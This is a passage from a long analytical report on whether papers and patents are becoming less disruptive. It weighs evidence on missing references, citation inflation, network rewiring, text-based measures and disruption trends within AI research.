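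This is a strong answer to the hand check, which shows that SciSciNet loses reference lists but gives little evidence about the database behind the original result. The answer does less to explain the 972,161 papers that scored 1 in Web of Science. Checking a sample of those papers by hand would be more informative than either side's comparison. The point about editorials also doesn't support keeping zero-reference records in the average, because an editorial that cites nothing and a research paper whose references are missing both score 1 for reasons unrelated to disruption.

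Park and colleagues argue that excluding works with no references would bias a study of disruption against the most original inventions, because work that opens a new field may have little to cite. They list founding patents in biotechnology that cite no earlier patents, including César Milstein and Georges Köhler's on monoclonal antibodies and the one at issue in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the US Supreme Court case on whether living organisms can be patented. But a patent with no references scores 1 after a single citation, whether it founded an industry or had no further influence, so keeping these patents in the data does not help the index distinguish between the two. The argument also depends on genuine cases being common enough to matter, and the critics found only two in a hundred in their sample of patents.

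### How large the remaining decline is

Statistical significance does little to resolve this dispute. A result is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large, and with 22 million papers, chance rarely produces even a small difference. The standard errors on Park and colleagues' yearly estimates for papers are about 0.002, so a difference of 0.004 between two years would pass the usual test. In Holst and colleagues' table, some estimates for the early 1950s round to 0.00 and are still significant. The test makes it very unlikely that the remaining decline is random noise, and Park and colleagues are right that looking at a graph can't replace it. But the test can't show whether the decline is large enough to matter, and it can't detect a systematic error such as missing references, which would also produce a highly significant trend.

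To show the size of the decline, Park and colleagues describe the fall of 0.082 for papers as equal to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131), although that gap is 0.091. They also compare the fall of 0.155 for patents with the gap between an average patent (0.123) and 37 landmark patents (0.270), which is slightly smaller.

The Nobel comparison is less dramatic than it sounds. The gap is modest partly because the index often fails to pick out major work, as the tests against prizes showed. The average of 0.040 for ordinary papers depends on including the papers that score 1, many of which may be the disputed records.

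Their other main comparison uses percentile ranks, which show where a paper stands relative to all the others. The SciSciNet scores they used already excluded zero-reference records. The average rank fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. On the same scale, the shift towards citing older work was 13.2 points, the rise in women's share of authors was 13.6, the growth of international teams was 7.1 and the growth in team size was 28.0. They also found falls on four alternative measures, again without zero-reference records. For example, the version of the index without N_k fell by 16 points in Web of Science and by nearly 10 in SciSciNet.

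These results are the best evidence that zero-reference records do not explain the whole decline, since it appears in the critics' preferred database even without those records. But a percentile rank ignores how far apart the scores are. Most papers score close to zero, where a tiny change in score can move a paper past millions of others. According to Park and colleagues, a rise of 0.082 would lift the median paper to the 93rd percentile, although it covers only about 4% of the range from −1 to 1. A fall of 15.5 percentile points shows that recent papers rank lower, but it doesn't show that their place in science has changed much, especially since the papers that researchers consider their own most groundbreaking do not score higher than their others.

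The fall of 0.082 is also much smaller than the one that drew attention in 2023. Over the same 65 years, the unadjusted average had fallen by 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences. These figures are not strictly comparable with 0.082, because the regression holds several other variables constant. For instance, in Park and colleagues' model each additional author in a field's average team raises the predicted score by about 0.008. Growth in team size therefore offset part of the year effect, so the average plotted on a graph fell by less than the year effect alone implies. That may help explain why Holst and colleagues found an almost flat curve in Web of Science while Park and colleagues estimated a clear decline.

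### Patent references from before 1976

The two sides' estimates for patents are nearly identical, at 0.16 and 0.155, because both used the same data and almost the same model. But the control for zero-reference records corrects only for patents that lost every reference. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) show in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* that many other patents lost some of their references.

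The 2023 study used PatentsView, a database that holds machine-readable patents only from 1976 onwards, and excluded references to anything earlier. This removes a large share of the references in a patent from 1980 but hardly affects one from 2010, which mostly cites recent inventions. Macher and colleagues give the example of a patent issued in 1980 that cites 13 others, all from between 1958 and 1974, and so has no references in the study's data. A patent issued in 2003 keeps all 11 of its references, the oldest of which is from 1987.

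Losing only some references can also raise a score. In the example that scored 0.125, suppose that 3 of the 5 joint citers and 15 of the 25 other papers had cited none of the focal paper's references except the missing ones. Papers citing only the focal paper would rise from 10 to 13, joint citers would fall from 5 to 2, and the remaining group would fall from 25 to 10. The score would be (13 − 2)/25 = 0.44. A control variable for zero-reference records would not correct this, because the paper still has some references.

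Macher and colleagues restored the missing references for 3.66 million patents. In the data that start in 1976, 38% of patents from 1980 had no references, compared with fewer than 2% in the full data. Restoring the references lowered the average disruption score for 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09. They calculate that the 1976 cut-off accounts for 88% of the decline in patent scores between 1980 and 2010. To test this, they moved the cut-off to 1986 and then to 1996. Each time, scores were very high just after the new cut-off and then fell steeply towards the corrected curve, so the timing of the apparent collapse changed with the cut-off.

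The error also varies by technology. It is largest for mechanical inventions, where patents cite older work, and smallest for information technology. Macher and colleagues also found an error in the opposite direction. Under a 1999 law, the US patent office began publishing applications before deciding whether to grant them, and newer patents often cite these applications. Leaving out those citations makes recent patents look too disruptive. With both corrections, the average still falls slightly between 1980 and 2016, but it is fairly stable from 2005. The University of Basel's *Research has lost none of its innovative drive*, which describes the version published in *Research Policy* in 2024, gives the corrected average for 2005 as 0.04.

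This is the most decisive result in the dispute because Macher and colleagues recovered the actual references instead of modeling their absence. It also likely explains why controlling for zero-reference records removed a smaller share of the decline for patents than for papers. Using the original patent curve to measure how fast invention was becoming less disruptive would have overstated the decline about eightfold. No one has restored the missing references for the papers in a comparable way, so their corrected trend is less certain.

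### The exchange in *Nature*

The critics submitted their comment to *Nature* in 2023, and the journal published it almost three years later, on 12 August 2026, with a reply by Park, Leahey and Funk (2026). The published title is milder than that of the 2024 preprint, which called dataset artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline. The new title says that they "can partially drive" it.

The critics' university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less cautious in its statement on the publication. It quotes Vincent Ginis, who led the research, as saying that "almost the entire decline" disappears once the errors are corrected. He adds that this means only that the earlier study can't support a conclusion, not that science is becoming more groundbreaking. For papers, "almost the entire decline" fits the curves that leave out scores of 1 better than it fits the team's own regression, in which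 a quarter of the decline remained.

INSEAD's statement calls the remaining decline "large" and repeats the comparison with Nobel laureates. It says one in five works in the critics' sample is not research, and that the sample includes obituaries and children's books. It also says more than 100 independent studies have documented declining disruptiveness. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the studies used the same index and databases, because those studies could share the same errors.

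The two teams also disagree about how the critics used Web of Science. In The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* (2026), Holst answers the complaint about SciSciNet by saying that his team reconstructed the original Web of Science analysis and that the criticism holds there too. Funk told the magazine that Holst's team had done the reconstruction improperly.

Both sides now accept that the published histograms left out the works scoring 1, and that a work with no recorded references scores 1 once anyone cites it. Both also find some decline after controlling for such works, and they agree on its size for patents. For papers, one side estimates a decline of about 0.04 and the other 0.082, using different databases. They have not settled whether either figure is large, whether works that genuinely have no references belong in the average, or how many of the Web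 of Science papers that score 1 are errors.

Researchers also disagree about what caused the remaining decline. Park and colleagues attribute it to a real change in how research builds on earlier work. But even a database with no missing references would contain far more papers and longer reference lists in 2010 than in 1945. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argue that this growth alone should lower the average score.

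## How longer reference lists lower the disruption index

The average article in *Nature* listed 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020, while the number of articles the journal published each year stayed about the same. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) reports these figures and argues that longer reference lists lower the index by arithmetic, whether or not research has changed.

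Citation inflation is the growth in the total number of citations as papers multiply and reference lists lengthen. In Web of Science, the number of papers grew by about 3.3% a year and the average reference list by about 1.8%, so the total number of citations grew by about 5.1% a year and doubled every 13.6 years. The same number of citations therefore means less in a later year. The median number of citations a paper received in its first five years rose from 2 for papers from the 1980s to 9 for papers from the 2000s.

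### Why the score moves towards zero

The argument rests on the relation between the standard score and the variant without N_k, here called CD_nok:

CD = CD_nok / (1 + R_k), where R_k = N_k / (N_i + N_j)

CD_nok always lies between −1 and 1, but R_k has no upper limit. In the running example, R_k is 1.67 and the score is 0.125. If N_k doubles from 25 to 50 and nothing else changes, R_k doubles to 3.33 and the score falls to 5/65, or 0.077. The table shows further doublings of N_k and includes a second paper with the opposite balance of citations.

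| N_k | R_k | Score if N_i = 10 and N_j = 5 | Score if N_i = 5 and N_j = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.7 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 50 | 3.3 | 0.077 | −0.077 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.043 | −0.043 |
| 200 | 13.3 | 0.023 | −0.023 |

Both scores approach zero, even though the people citing each paper treat it exactly as before. For this reason, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli prefer to say in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) that the index converges to zero rather than decreases.

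R_k grows with the length of the reference list because each extra reference has its own citations. Suppose a focal paper has 10 references, each cited about as often as the paper itself. Papers that cite only the references then outnumber papers that cite the focal paper by roughly ten to one. With 20 references, the ratio is roughly twenty to one.

Petersen and colleagues reach the same result with a different argument. They reason that N_k grows with the total number of citations, which is the number of papers times the average number of references, while N_i + N_j grows only with the number of papers, because each later paper can cite the focal paper only once. The claim about N_i + N_j looks wrong. A field that doubles in size has twice as many citations shared among twice as many papers, so the average paper receives no more than before. Citations per paper rise instead with the length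 of reference lists. But N_k then rises with the square of that length, so the ratio of N_k to N_i + N_j still grows in proportion to length.

The data fit this fairly well. Petersen and colleagues analyzed 29.5 million articles from Microsoft Academic Graph, published between 1945 and 2012. They found that R_k rose roughly in line with the average number of references and was far above 1 for nearly the whole period. The average reference list in that database grew from 9 works in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s.

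A longer reference list is also more likely to include a famous work, and famous works collect more citations than they used to. A paper at the 99th percentile had about 55 citations in 1965 and about 125 in 2005. Petersen and colleagues compared two hypothetical papers that differ only in how many citations one of their references receives. The disruption index is 0.69 when that number is typical of the 1980s and 0.45 when it is typical of the 2000s.

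The formula also limits what citation inflation can explain. A larger R_k moves a score toward zero without changing its sign, so it lowers an average only if that average starts above zero. It has no effect on zero-reference records, because their N_k is always zero. Holst and colleagues obtained a nearly flat Web of Science curve when they excluded papers scoring 1, which leaves little decline for longer reference lists to explain.

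### Simulated citation networks

Reference lists, citing habits and the content of research all change together in a real citation network, so Petersen and colleagues simulated a literature in which they controlled reference lists and citing habits and left out content. The simulation starts with 30 papers and runs for 150 years, with the number of new papers growing by 3.3% a year. For each new paper, it picks an earlier paper to cite, favouring those that already have many citations. It then copies a few entries from that paper's reference list, and repeats both steps until the new paper's list is full. The copying produces the joint citations that N_j counts. No simulated paper is more original than any other, so any trend in the disruption scores comes from the citing rules.

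When every paper's reference list stayed at 25 works, the average score rose slowly, even though the number of papers grew. When reference lists started at 5 works and grew by 1.8% a year, the average fell at about the rate that Park, Leahey and Funk reported for real papers. Capping the lists at 25 references after year 92 turned the fall into a slow rise. The 2025 study repeated the test with two sets of ten networks and found the same reversal when reference lists stopped growing at 34 works.

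In these simulations, longer reference lists lowered the index, but a larger number of papers did not. Contrary to what Petersen and colleagues expected, more copying of references slightly raised the index, because copied references often point to papers too old to fall within the five-year window.

A simulation of this kind can show that a decline as large as the published one could occur without any change in originality, but not that the real decline happened that way. In the model, science is a single field where all papers from the same year have equally long reference lists and no references are missing. Missing references also appear able to produce most of the published decline for papers, and longer reference lists and missing references can't each account for nearly all of it.

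### Short and long articles in the same journal

From 2011, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) let authors choose between its traditional format and a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. The journal reviewed both in the same way. Petersen and colleagues compared 18,644 articles from 2011 to 2015, about one in eight of them in PNAS Plus. The PNAS Plus articles averaged 57 references and the others 41, but the two groups had similar citation counts and team sizes.

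The outcome was each score's distance from zero, because citation inflation should pull both positive and negative scores towards zero. The scores of PNAS Plus articles were slightly closer to zero, and in a regression that also included team size and citations, the difference in reference lists accounted for the whole gap. According to the regression, doubling the number of references moves a score about 0.0027 closer to zero, which is roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores vary). The paper's figure of 0.6 is for multiplying the references by about 2.7.

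Authors chose the format, so the groups could differ in ways the data do not record, and long articles may report different kinds of work. Still, this comparison is better controlled than any comparison between decades, because the articles come from the same journal and the same years. If extra space alone lowers the score, a literature that moved from printed pages to the web should show some decline for that reason.

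The size of the decline is less clear. For PNAS articles, moving from 41 to 57 references changes the predicted score by about 0.0013. An earlier regression in the 2023 paper by Petersen and colleagues, on 3 million articles from 1990 to 2009, found a much larger effect, with a move from 5 to 50 references lowering the score by about 0.06. At that rate, the growth of the average list from 9 to 23 references would lower the score by about 0.024. At the PNAS rate, it would bring the score about 0.004 closer to zero. One likely reason for the difference is that each further doubling of N_k shrinks the score less than the one before, as the table above shows. PNAS articles already had long reference lists, so most of the shrinkage had already happened.

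### The regression on 7.8 million papers

For their largest test, Petersen and colleagues used 7.8 million papers published between 1995 and 2015 and listed in SciSciNet. They estimated how disruption scores changed over time within each journal, adjusting for the number of references, the number of citations and team size, and allowing each of these to have a nonlinear effect.

After these adjustments, the average score rose slightly between 2005 and 2015. The total change since 1995 was 0.00045, or 0.06 of a standard deviation, which Petersen and colleagues describe as "at the level of noise". The result is evidence that the trend was flat, and the small rise is not a good reason to think that science became more disruptive.

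The same data cast doubt on Wu and colleagues' well-known 2019 finding that large teams are less disruptive than small ones. With the number of references held constant, a paper with 25 authors scored slightly higher on the disruption index than one with 2 (0.09 standard deviations). Petersen and colleagues suspect that almost anything that has grown over the decades will appear to be associated with lower disruption, because the index fell over the same period.

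The regression's biggest weakness is that its sample starts in 1995. Park and colleagues estimated a fall of 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and about 0.064 of that came before 1995. Petersen and colleagues' sample therefore covers only the remaining 0.018, and it can't test whether disruption fell in the decades after the Second World War.

Their sample also leaves out papers with fewer than 10 references. This removes editorials and many records with missing references, but also some short research papers. The rule would exclude Watson and Crick's paper on DNA, which cited six works. It would probably also exclude most papers from the 1960s, when the average paper had only nine references.

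Holding the number of references constant could remove part of a real trend. Reference lists may have grown partly because new work depends on more earlier work, which is close to what the index is supposed to detect. Petersen and colleagues attribute much of the growth to online publishing, which removed limits on space, and to authors who cite themselves or their colleagues for advantage. The PNAS comparison suggests that format matters, but it does not show how much of the growth since 1945 was due to format.

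Petersen and colleagues also wrongly claimed that the original study's regression left out each paper's own number of references. Their objection to a linear control for that number is more useful, because the index's formula implies that the first few references matter far more than the fiftieth.

### Weighting papers by their citations

A yearly average gives every paper the same weight. A paper with two citations and a score of −1 cancels out a paper with 1,000 citations and a score of 1. In *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (2023), Bentley, Borycz and colleagues argue that the second paper should count for more. They multiplied each paper's score by its average number of citations per year, c, added up the results, and divided by the total of those citation counts:

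weighted score = sum of (c × CD5) / sum of c

If both papers had received their citations over the same period, their plain average would be zero and their weighted average would be 998/1,002, or almost 1.

Bentley and colleagues applied this formula to the data from the 2023 *Nature* study. The weighted average had fallen close to zero by about 1970 and stayed there, with a modest rise after 2000. They concluded that there was little evidence of a recent decline and suggested that disruption was increasing.

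The flat line since 1970 is more informative than the small rise because it shows that the most-cited papers did not become noticeably less disruptive on this index. But it doesn't isolate the effect of citation inflation. Weighting leaves R_k in every paper's score and mainly reduces the influence of little-cited papers, including those whose records list no references. Some of the difference from the original curve may therefore come from missing references.

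Bentley and colleagues' explanation for the original decline is also doubtful. They attribute it largely to exponential growth in the number of papers, which is in the denominator of the yearly average. But an average doesn't fall just because it covers more papers, and in Petersen and colleagues' simulations, growth in the number of papers did not lower the average.

Changing the formula does not always remove the downward trend. *A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption* (2023) compares alternative measures of disruption in the American Physical Society's journals between 1950 and 2010. All but two of the measures fell, and one of the exceptions was the plain citation count. The measures often gave different results for individual papers but followed similar trends, which the study attributes to changes in the structure of the whole citation network.

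### The rewired-network test

Park, Leahey and Funk anticipated part of this criticism in 2023. They tried subtracting a paper's number of references from N_k, but this hardly alters the score. If N_k is 985 and the paper has 20 references, the score rises from 0.0050 to 0.0051. They also compared the real citation network with randomized versions of it.

The test works by swapping citations. If paper A cites B and paper C cites D, a program can make A cite D and C cite B, provided that the publication years match. It repeats such swaps until it has made 100 for every citation in the network. Each paper keeps its year, its number of references and its number of citations, but who cites whom is now random. The researchers made ten rewired copies and calculated a z-score for each paper:

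z = (observed CD − average CD in the rewired copies) / standard deviation in the rewired copies

The average z-score was negative and fell over time. They concluded that papers and patents were less disruptive than chance would predict, and that the gap was widening.

Holst and colleagues plotted the disruption scores of the rewired networks and found that their average fell at almost the same rate as the real network's. The gap between the two averages narrowed, and the z-scores fell only because the standard deviation in the rewired networks shrank faster than the gap. The researchers attribute the decline in the rewired networks to records with no references, which still have none after rewiring and so still score 1.

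Petersen and colleagues add that rewiring also preserves the length of every reference list, and therefore the effect of citation inflation. In a large random network, a later paper almost never cites both the focal paper and one of its references. Rewiring therefore moves the joint citers from N_j into N_i, and the score becomes about 1/(1 + R_k). In the running example, the rewired score is 15/40, or 0.375, compared with an observed score of 0.125. If N_k doubles to 50, the rewired score falls to 0.23 and the observed score to 0.077, which narrows the gap from 0.25 to 0.15. A random network would show declining disruption as reference lists grew.

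Park and colleagues reply that the rewiring deliberately keeps N_k nearly unchanged so that the test can subtract its effect. They consider comparing the two networks' average scores a mistake, because both networks contain the same N_k, and they argue that N_k can't be driving the z-scores down.

The algebra supports them on that last point. Doubling N_k in the example narrows the gap, but it reduces the spread among the rewired copies in the same proportion, so the z-score stays the same. The z-score therefore measures how far the number of joint citers exceeds chance. This kind of measure has its own bias over time because, other things being equal, it becomes more extreme as papers collect more citations, even if the share of joint citers is constant. The median paper's citation count more than quadrupled between the 1980s and the 2000s.

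To compare averages directly, Park and colleagues propose using CD_nok, which has no N_k to preserve. On this measure, the observed average falls for both papers and patents, while the rewired average stays flat. They take this as evidence that the decline is real and not caused by a changing share of zero-reference records.

The flat line doesn't help distinguish a real decline in disruption from an effect of missing references. Rewiring removes almost all joint citations, so nearly every paper in the random network has a CD_nok of about 1, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The random network's average would therefore stay flat however the number of missing references changed, while the real network's average would fall as zero-reference records became rarer. Park and colleagues' separate finding that CD_nok also falls among papers with recorded references is better support for their position.

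But longer reference lists may lower CD_nok too. If a focal paper cites 30 works instead of 10, and later papers also cite more works, a later paper that cites it has more chances to share at least one of its references. One shared reference moves that later paper from N_i to N_j. When Petersen and colleagues simulated growing reference lists, CD_nok fell in a way that resembled the real trend. They accept that CD_nok is less sensitive to citation inflation than the standard index.

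Another analysis by Park and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the network's structure contributes to the decline. They added each paper's rewired score to their regression, alongside the control for zero-reference records. The estimated decline for papers between 1945 and 2010 was then 0.044, compared with 0.082 without the rewired score. For patents between 1980 and 2010, it was 0.068 instead of 0.155. Both declines are still statistically significant, and Park and colleagues present them as confirming their original result, but the new control removed nearly half of the remaining decline for papers and more than half for patents. It may also have removed too little, because the regression treats the rewired score as an additive term, whereas in the formula 1/(1 + R_k) multiplies CD_nok. The patent estimate also relies on data that omit references to patents from before 1976.

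## Evidence on disruption from text, products and AI research

Missing references and longer reference lists distort citation measures, but they can't affect the wording of a patent or the features of a car. Park and colleagues therefore argue, in their reply to Holst's team, that faulty citation data can't be the whole explanation if measures that use no citations also show a decline. They support this argument with an inventory of 105 studies on trends in disruption, which also appeared as a separate paper in February 2026.

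### An inventory of 105 studies

Park, Leahey, Funk and others compiled the inventory by starting from known articles, tracing later works that cited them, and then searching databases such as Google Scholar. They kept studies with original results on how disruption had changed over time, whatever the direction, if they used an established disruption index or explicitly examined "disruption". The oldest of the 105 entries is Funk and Owen-Smith's 2017 paper, and 85 date from 2023 or later.

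The great majority of entries report a decline, but at least nine report a rise, a rebound, a flat trend or mixed results. For example, disruption rose in fetal surgery between 1975 and 2021 and in a group of Asian journals between 2010 and 2019. Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025), one of the largest studies to find a decline, covers 114 million papers. The decline persisted after checks for citation inflation and zero-reference records.

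The 105 entries are not independent tests, because most use the CD index or a close relative and they draw on a handful of databases. Many use Microsoft Academic Graph, and many others use OpenAlex or SciSciNet, which both grew out of it. Most of the patent studies use US patent records, often starting in 1976 or later. Any of them that leaves out references to older patents will reproduce the false decline that Macher and colleagues found.

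The tally even counts the 2024 preprint by Holst and colleagues as evidence of decline, because part of the trend survived their corrections. Other entries don't measure a trend in disruption directly. One study found that papers in questionable journals scored about 0.05 on disruption, against 0.14 for other papers, and that such journals' share of publications was growing. The inventory lists this as "compositional evidence" of declining disruption.

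Park and colleagues also argue that a rise in the index in young fields such as fetal surgery suggests it is detecting something real, because "mechanical artifacts do not generate structured exceptions". But artefacts can also vary by field. The missing patent references, for instance, distorted the index far more for mechanical inventions than for information technology. A rise in one field is therefore weak evidence that the decline elsewhere is genuine.

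About a dozen of the entries avoid citations altogether, and they are the most useful ones for this dispute.

### What the words in patents and papers show

Bowen, Frésard and Hoberg (2019), in *Technological disruptiveness and the evolution of IPOs and sell-outs*, analyzed the text of US patents from 1930 to 2010. They scored each patent by how quickly the use of its vocabulary was growing across all patents, so a patent written in the terms of an emerging technology scores high. The average score fell after 1950, and by 2010 it was about a quarter of its peak. The decline remained after they adjusted for the type of technology and the inventors' location.

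This is probably the best evidence in the inventory that something about invention changed, because gaps in citation records can't have produced it. It is less clear what changed, because the measure tracks how fast technical language spreads. A patent that makes a small improvement to a new technology can use the same fast-growing words as the patent that introduced it, so the score may have little to do with whether an invention replaced earlier ones.

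The original 2023 study, *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, also included tests based on text. Park, Leahey and Funk reasoned that disruptive work should introduce new vocabulary, so for each field and year they divided the number of different words in titles by the total number of words. This ratio fell over time. They ran the same test on abstracts, but for papers, only from 1992, because Web of Science has abstracts for just 4.45% of their earlier papers.

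The ratio is known to fall as a body of text grows. Common words keep recurring while new ones become rarer, so the number of different words rises more slowly than the total. If it rises with the 0.6 power of the total, then ten times as many words will include only about four times as many different ones, and the ratio will drop by about 60%. Scientific output grew greatly over the period, so some of the decline would have occurred even if each paper had been as original as before.

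A related test has a similar problem. Park and colleagues measured the share of word pairs in each year's titles that had never appeared together in that field before. The stock of used pairs can only grow, and every pair in the first year counts as new because the data contain no earlier titles.

Their comparison of verbs is harder to explain this way. Common verbs in early titles included "produce", "form", "prepare" and "measure". By 2010, "improve", "enhance", "use" and "associate" had largely replaced them. The shift fits a move from discovery towards refinement, but the comparison covers only the ten most frequent verbs and does not adjust for the mix of fields. Medical research titles often report that one thing is associated with another, so growth in that field could explain part of the change even if no field became less inventive.

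Other researchers have used patent text and found no steady decline. Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared each US patent with the patents before and after it:

importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

Kelly and colleagues gave a patent a high score if it differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. They treated the highest-scoring patents as breakthroughs and tracked how common they were from 1840 onwards. Breakthroughs came in waves, driven by electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computing and communications after 1980. The uncorrected disruption index for patents fell most steeply during the last wave.

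This study is not in the inventory, whose compilers left out research on novelty and "breakthrough innovation" unless it also explicitly addressed disruption. They describe this as conservative, since much of that research also reports declines. Because of this exclusion, the tally can't be used to estimate how often related measures disagree.

A direct comparison suggests that citation and text measures of disruption often disagree. In *Text vs. citations* (2025), Alex Yang calculated both the CD index and a text-based breakthrough measure for more than six million US patents from 1980 to 2017. The CD index fell steadily, while the text measure rose and fell with the business cycle. Because the patents were the same, the difference must come from what the two measures count.

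Bowen and colleagues' finding of a decline and Kelly and colleagues' finding of waves of breakthroughs can both be correct, because the first study averages over all patents and the second follows only the highest-scoring ones. An average can fall by three quarters while breakthroughs become more common if the number of ordinary patents grows fast enough.

### Displaced companies and similar products

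*Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020) uses company records from 1976 to 2017 to estimate how likely a leading firm was to lose its position to a rival. That likelihood rose from 1970 until the late 1990s, then fell sharply from about 2000. In a 2022 book, Bessen puts the recent risk at less than half its late-1990s level.

Park and colleagues cite this work as evidence of declining disruption that doesn't depend on citations, but its timing fits badly with the fall in citation-based scores. Scores for papers fell mostly before 1980. The uncorrected scores for patents fell mostly between 1980 and 2000, when leading firms were becoming easier to displace. Two measures of the same underlying decline should not move in opposite directions for two decades. After 2000, the displacement rate dropped, but the patent scores soon levelled off.

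Firms can also become harder to displace for reasons unrelated to the supply of new ideas. Peters and Walsh (2022) attribute part of the decline in new firms to slower population growth. In his book, Bessen blames large companies' use of software to dominate their industries. If he is right, research could be as productive as ever while its benefits go to firms already in the lead.

Studies of products stay closer to the original index, keeping its formula but replacing citations with similarity between products. Jeong and Lee (2025) applied this method to 12,554 mobile devices released between 1994 and 2023, linking devices that shared features such as an operating system, camera or chipset. A device counts as disruptive if later devices resemble it but not its predecessors. For all four companies they examined, the most disruptive devices belonged to the earliest product lines. He and Lee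 (2025) built a similar index for 4,114 car models sold between 2014 and 2023 and found "a clear downward trend".

Replacing citations removes the problem of lost reference lists, but it may bring back the problem of a starting date. The earliest car in a data set that begins in 2014 has no predecessors in the data, so the standard formula gives it a perfect score, just as it does a zero-reference record. Cars from 2015 have only one year of possible predecessors, while cars from 2023 have nine. Unless researchers correct for this, the first products will look disruptive and scores will fall as the data set accumulates predecessors, even if innovation has not slowed. A decade is also very short for a trend in car design, since the petrol engine, the electric motor and the assembly line all came long before 2014.

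The same concern applies to a study of forró, a Brazilian style of music, which compares the sound of 27,352 songs released from 1945 to 2016 and finds that the most disruptive ones cluster in the early years. Early songs in a genre may be more original, but they also have fewer earlier songs to resemble. In a study of about 11,000 Japanese woodblock prints, disruption fell over the whole collection but stayed stable within particular schools of artists, so the overall decline may partly reflect which schools produced the later prints.

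### The share and the number of disruptive works

Most headlines about declining disruption concern an average or a share. The share of disruptive works can fall because fewer of them are produced or because more of other works are, and these two causes have very different implications for the pace of progress.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025) analyzed 41 million papers in *Innovation by displacement*. The share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Park and colleagues (2023) had also found that this number was stable and called it the "conservation" of highly disruptive work.

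At the 3.3% annual growth that Petersen and colleagues report for Web of Science, yearly output would grow about sixfold between 1965 and 2020. If the number of highly disruptive papers stayed constant, their share would fall by about 83%. The number of papers with any positive score would more than double, even with the drop in their share from 50% to 20%. Whether disruptive science has grown, stagnated or shrunk therefore depends on the score threshold and on whether one measures the number of papers or their share.

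The evidence that extra papers simply dilute a fixed supply of breakthroughs is mixed. After adjusting for field and year, Park and colleagues found that doubling the number of new papers in a field went with a fall of about 0.003 in the average disruption score, while doubling the number of new patents went with a rise of about 0.0025. Both effects are tiny. Chu and Evans (2021) found a much stronger pattern for the share of disruptive papers, which dropped from about 49% to 13% as fields grew. Most scores are so close to zero that a small shift can change the sign of many papers' scores, which may explain why the share moves much more than the average.

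In the 2023 data, the constant number includes every paper that scored exactly 1. If most of these are zero-reference records, the number mostly counts incomplete records and is weak evidence about breakthroughs. Researchers would need to remove or repair those records before relying on it.

*Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2023), a revised version of Macher and colleagues' study, finds that on the corrected data the number of highly disruptive patents has increased since 1980, particularly since 2008. Information technology contributed much of the increase after 2008. The best available patent data therefore show slightly lower average disruptiveness but a larger number of highly disruptive inventions. The implications of a constant or rising number of breakthroughs for r depend on how much research effort went into them.

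### Disruption within AI research

Takeoff models depend on the returns to AI research, and evidence from science as a whole may be a poor guide to those returns. A few studies have applied disruption measures directly to AI, with conflicting results.

The most optimistic result in the inventory comes from *Will Affiliation Diversity Promote the Disruptiveness of Papers in Artificial Intelligence?* (Tang, Li and Yi, 2024), which analyzed 646,100 AI papers published between 1950 and 2019. According to the inventory, their average disruptiveness declined until 2014 and then showed "startling upward trends" as deep learning took hold.

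That reading is doubtful because the study's abstract uses the phrase "startling upward trends" for affiliation diversity (how varied the authors' institutions are) and doesn't mention a rise in disruptiveness. The compilers may have confused the two trends. The study's main finding is that papers by authors from different kinds of institution were up to 1.75% less disruptive than comparable papers by authors from similar ones. If that effect is causal, growing diversity would have slightly lowered disruption after 2014.

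Other studies of AI papers found declines. In a 2023 master's thesis, B. H. P. van Zutphen used Web of Science data from 1980 to 2020 and found that AI papers were still becoming less disruptive in the most recent years. Kun Tang and colleagues (2024) used content rather than citations to score 665,000 papers by AI researchers, published from 1961 to 2023, and also found a decline. Their result is useful because it covers the deep learning period and doesn't depend on reference lists, but any text measure that compares papers with earlier ones can become stricter as the number of earlier papers grows.

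*Decreasing disruption and increasing concentration of artificial intelligence* (Cao and Cai, 2026) examined US AI patents from 1976 to 2020. It reports a noticeable decline in disruption over the past two decades in nearly every branch of AI and concludes that the field has "entered the track of consolidation". The 1976 starting date is less of a concern than in the original patent study, because AI patents mostly cite recent work and the decline comes late in the period. Leaving out citations to patent applications would understate a decline rather than create one.

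| Study | Works | Period | Measure | Reported trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, Li and Yi | 646,100 AI papers | 1950–2019 | Citations | Fall to 2014, then a rise (according to the inventory) |
| Van Zutphen | AI papers | 1980–2020 | Citations | Still falling in the latest years |
| Kun Tang and colleagues | 665,000 papers by AI researchers | 1961–2023 | Text | Fall |
| Cao and Cai | US AI patents | 1976–2020 | Citations | Fall over the last two decades |

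Several factors could reconcile the rise after 2014, if it is real, with the other results. Tang, Li and Yi's data come from Microsoft Academic Graph, which stopped collecting papers at the end of 2021, so their latest papers had only two or three years to gather citations. The inventory also describes their result as an average percentile, which can rise even when a paper's score barely changes. Patents differ from papers because companies often patent applications of a method after researchers have published it. Papers on neural networks could therefore displace older approaches while patents built on those networks scored as consolidating.

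Cao and Cai's finding of a decline is probably the more reliable one, but it is hard to reconcile with treating disruption as a measure of progress. Disruption in AI patents fell over the two decades before 2020, a period that includes the rise of deep learning and some of the fastest progress in the field's history. AI systems went from struggling to recognise objects in photographs to writing fluent text. When thousands of engineers refine a method that works, one would expect their patents to consolidate earlier work.

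*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) tracks 143,000 researchers through 1.7 million papers published between 2000 and 2021. Moves from universities to companies became more common, and researchers who moved later published work that was less cited, less novel and less disruptive. The inventory lists this as evidence of decline, and the finding may matter for forecasts because companies now do much of the leading AI research.

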